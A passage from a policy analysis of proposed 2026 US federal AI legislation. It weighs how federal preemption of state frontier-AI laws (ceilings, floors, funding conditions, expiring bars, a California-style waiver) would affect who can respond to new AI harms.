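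The new bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the July break-in, which California's law did not. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a model, even if no one is hurt. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company used it only internally. The first order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a wilful offender could go to prison.

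That emergency power is broad but covers only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines almost exactly as SB 53 does. The risk must be "foreseeable", and the harm must come from a single incident, a condition the June draft had dropped. The Secretary could halt a model that seemed about to help release a virus, but not one whose effects built up slowly across millions of users.

The bar may also cover developers that the federal duties do not. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would face the closest scrutiny. Companies whose models fell below the computing threshold would have no federal duties. Yet the clause on state law applies to anyone who builds an AI model, and the reporting rules it bars include those on "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". On a literal reading, California could not require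 a small developer to report a strange new failure, and no federal rule would require it either.

The sponsors apparently meant the clause to be narrower. Their *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause matches the work the federal government would take over, and names the three state frontier laws as its targets. A court might limit the clause because its headings use the words "frontier AI". The clause also bars only "new" duties. That could mean duties added after the bill passed, in which case the clause would spare those three laws. Congress could settle both questions by changing a few words in the clause.

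King, who supports the bill, also sees a problem in letting officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If a company built an equally dangerous model using less computing power than the threshold, the federal rules would not cover that model unless Congress changed the law.

### Who could respond to a new harm

Suppose that in 2027 AI causes a serious harm that no statute describes. Under each of the federal limits below, attorneys general could probably still sue under generally applicable law, and Congress could pass a new statute. The limits differ in who else could write a rule.

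| Design | Who besides Congress could write a new rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket bar | States, but only through criminal law if Congress copied the moratorium's exemption | Depends almost entirely on Congress |
| Funding condition | Any state willing to lose the money | Poorer states may have little real choice |
| Federal ceiling | A federal agency, if Congress gave it the power | One agency can fail |
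| Federal floor | The agency and all fifty states | Does little to reduce fragmentation |
| Bar that expires | States, once it ends | The harm may come first |
| Bar limited to model development | States, for harms they can reach through rules on use | Misses dangers inside a laboratory |
| Federal rules that state attorneys general may enforce | The agency alone, if the rules are also a ceiling | More enforcers, but no new rules |
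| National rule with one permitted exception | The agency and the excepted state, whose rule others may copy | One state gains great influence |

In *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), the law professor William Buzbee compared regulatory floors with ceilings for risks such as pollution. If a regulator sets a floor too low, a state can go further, but nobody else can correct a ceiling that is too low. If a federal agency had a 50% chance of responding well to a new AI harm, and the states independently had a 30% chance, the chance of at least one good response would be 50% under a ceiling and 65% under a floor. The gain would be smaller if both relied on the same company reports and missed the same signs.

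A federal floor doesn't answer the complaint about fragmentation, since fifty states could each add a different rule on top. It also wouldn't let states loosen a federal rule that is too strict. A ceiling is easier to defend when the federal agency is well staffed and able to revise its rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to review their safety plan requirements every year, and could revoke an auditor's licence if technology made its methods obsolete. But an agency might not use these powers. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally been sceptical about AI safety concerns.

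Funding conditions formally leave the choice to each state. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it held that Congress could not threaten a state's entire Medicaid funding to force it to expand the programme. A modest condition on broadband money would probably survive in court if Congress wrote it clearly. Trump's order is more vulnerable because a president cannot add spending conditions that Congress has not authorised. California could give up the money and keep its law. Its refusal would matter more than another state's because most leading developers are there.

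An expiring federal bar on state AI laws works well if a new harm appears only after the bar ends. The earlier calculation showed how much less harmful a short bar is than a long one, but only on average. If Congress passed a three-year bar in early 2027 and the harm appeared that autumn, the states would have to wait more than two years to act. A bar limited to laws on model development would let them respond at once to a new kind of fraud, but not to a failure in a developer's own tests.

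Letting state attorneys general enforce federal rules would help small states most. Alabama now has trouble getting records from a company in San Francisco, but under the FRONTIER Act its attorney general could ask to receive incident and audit reports and could sue over violations. But a state could not sue a company while the US Attorney General was suing it over the same violation, and a state's case would pause if the federal government sued later. Neither government could use the act against a company whose conduct caused a new harm but broke no federal rule.

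Federal car emissions law shows how an exception for a single state can work. Since 1967 it has barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, but California, which regulated cars first, can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds one of a few specific faults, such as that California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards.

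California has used this exception against a harm that Congress did not have in mind in 1967. In 2002 the state passed a law to limit greenhouse gases from cars, and in 2005 it asked the EPA for a waiver. The EPA refused, but granted the waiver in 2009 under a new president, seven years after the law passed. The next year the federal government adopted similar standards for the whole country. Waivers are also easy to challenge. In 2025 Congress and Trump used a fast-track procedure to revoke three of California's later waivers, and the state sued.

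A similar exception for AI would leave the state with the most relevant powers free to respond, and would limit fragmentation to two sets of rules. It would also formalize California's dominance, which would annoy people who already object to California making policy for other states. The exception would be useful in an emergency only if it let California act first and defend its rule afterwards, because an AI developer might replace its models many times in seven years.

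### Whether state laws help or hinder Congress

Rinehart expected a federal bar on state AI laws to make Congress more likely to act, because members could no longer use those laws as an excuse for not acting. Defenders of the states reply that state laws put pressure on Congress and give it something to copy.

There is good evidence that federal drafters copied from state law. Bullock found that the Great American AI Act draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. Obernolte and Trahan named the California, New York and Illinois efforts in their article and described many of them as serious work. Congress had usable text on safety plans and incident reports because states had passed laws on both, and it could see from the arguments over SB 53 where the definitions needed work.

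The evidence that state laws put pressure on Congress is weaker but still considerable. Technology companies praised the draft even though it would have imposed audits on the largest of them, presumably because they wanted relief from state rules. In a 1985 article on the origins of federal environmental law, Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that carmakers made a similar bargain in the 1960s, accepting national emission standards because they feared a growing number of different state ones.

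Congress was under pressure from more than state laws in 2026. Trahan said she supported the draft because of Mythos's hacking ability, and the Hugging Face break-in gave the draft's sponsors another argument. Congress might have produced a similar bill after those events even if the states had done nothing, but it would have had fewer existing laws to draw on.

Rinehart's explanation may be true of some members, because members rarely announce that they are avoiding a decision. But it fits the history of privacy law poorly. Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law before California passed a broad one in 2018, so it did not need state laws as an excuse. His prediction that a bar on state AI laws would prompt Congress to act is untested, because Congress has not passed such a bar. State laws have given members much of the text for a frontier bill and a reason to negotiate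 over it, but they have not produced the votes to pass it.
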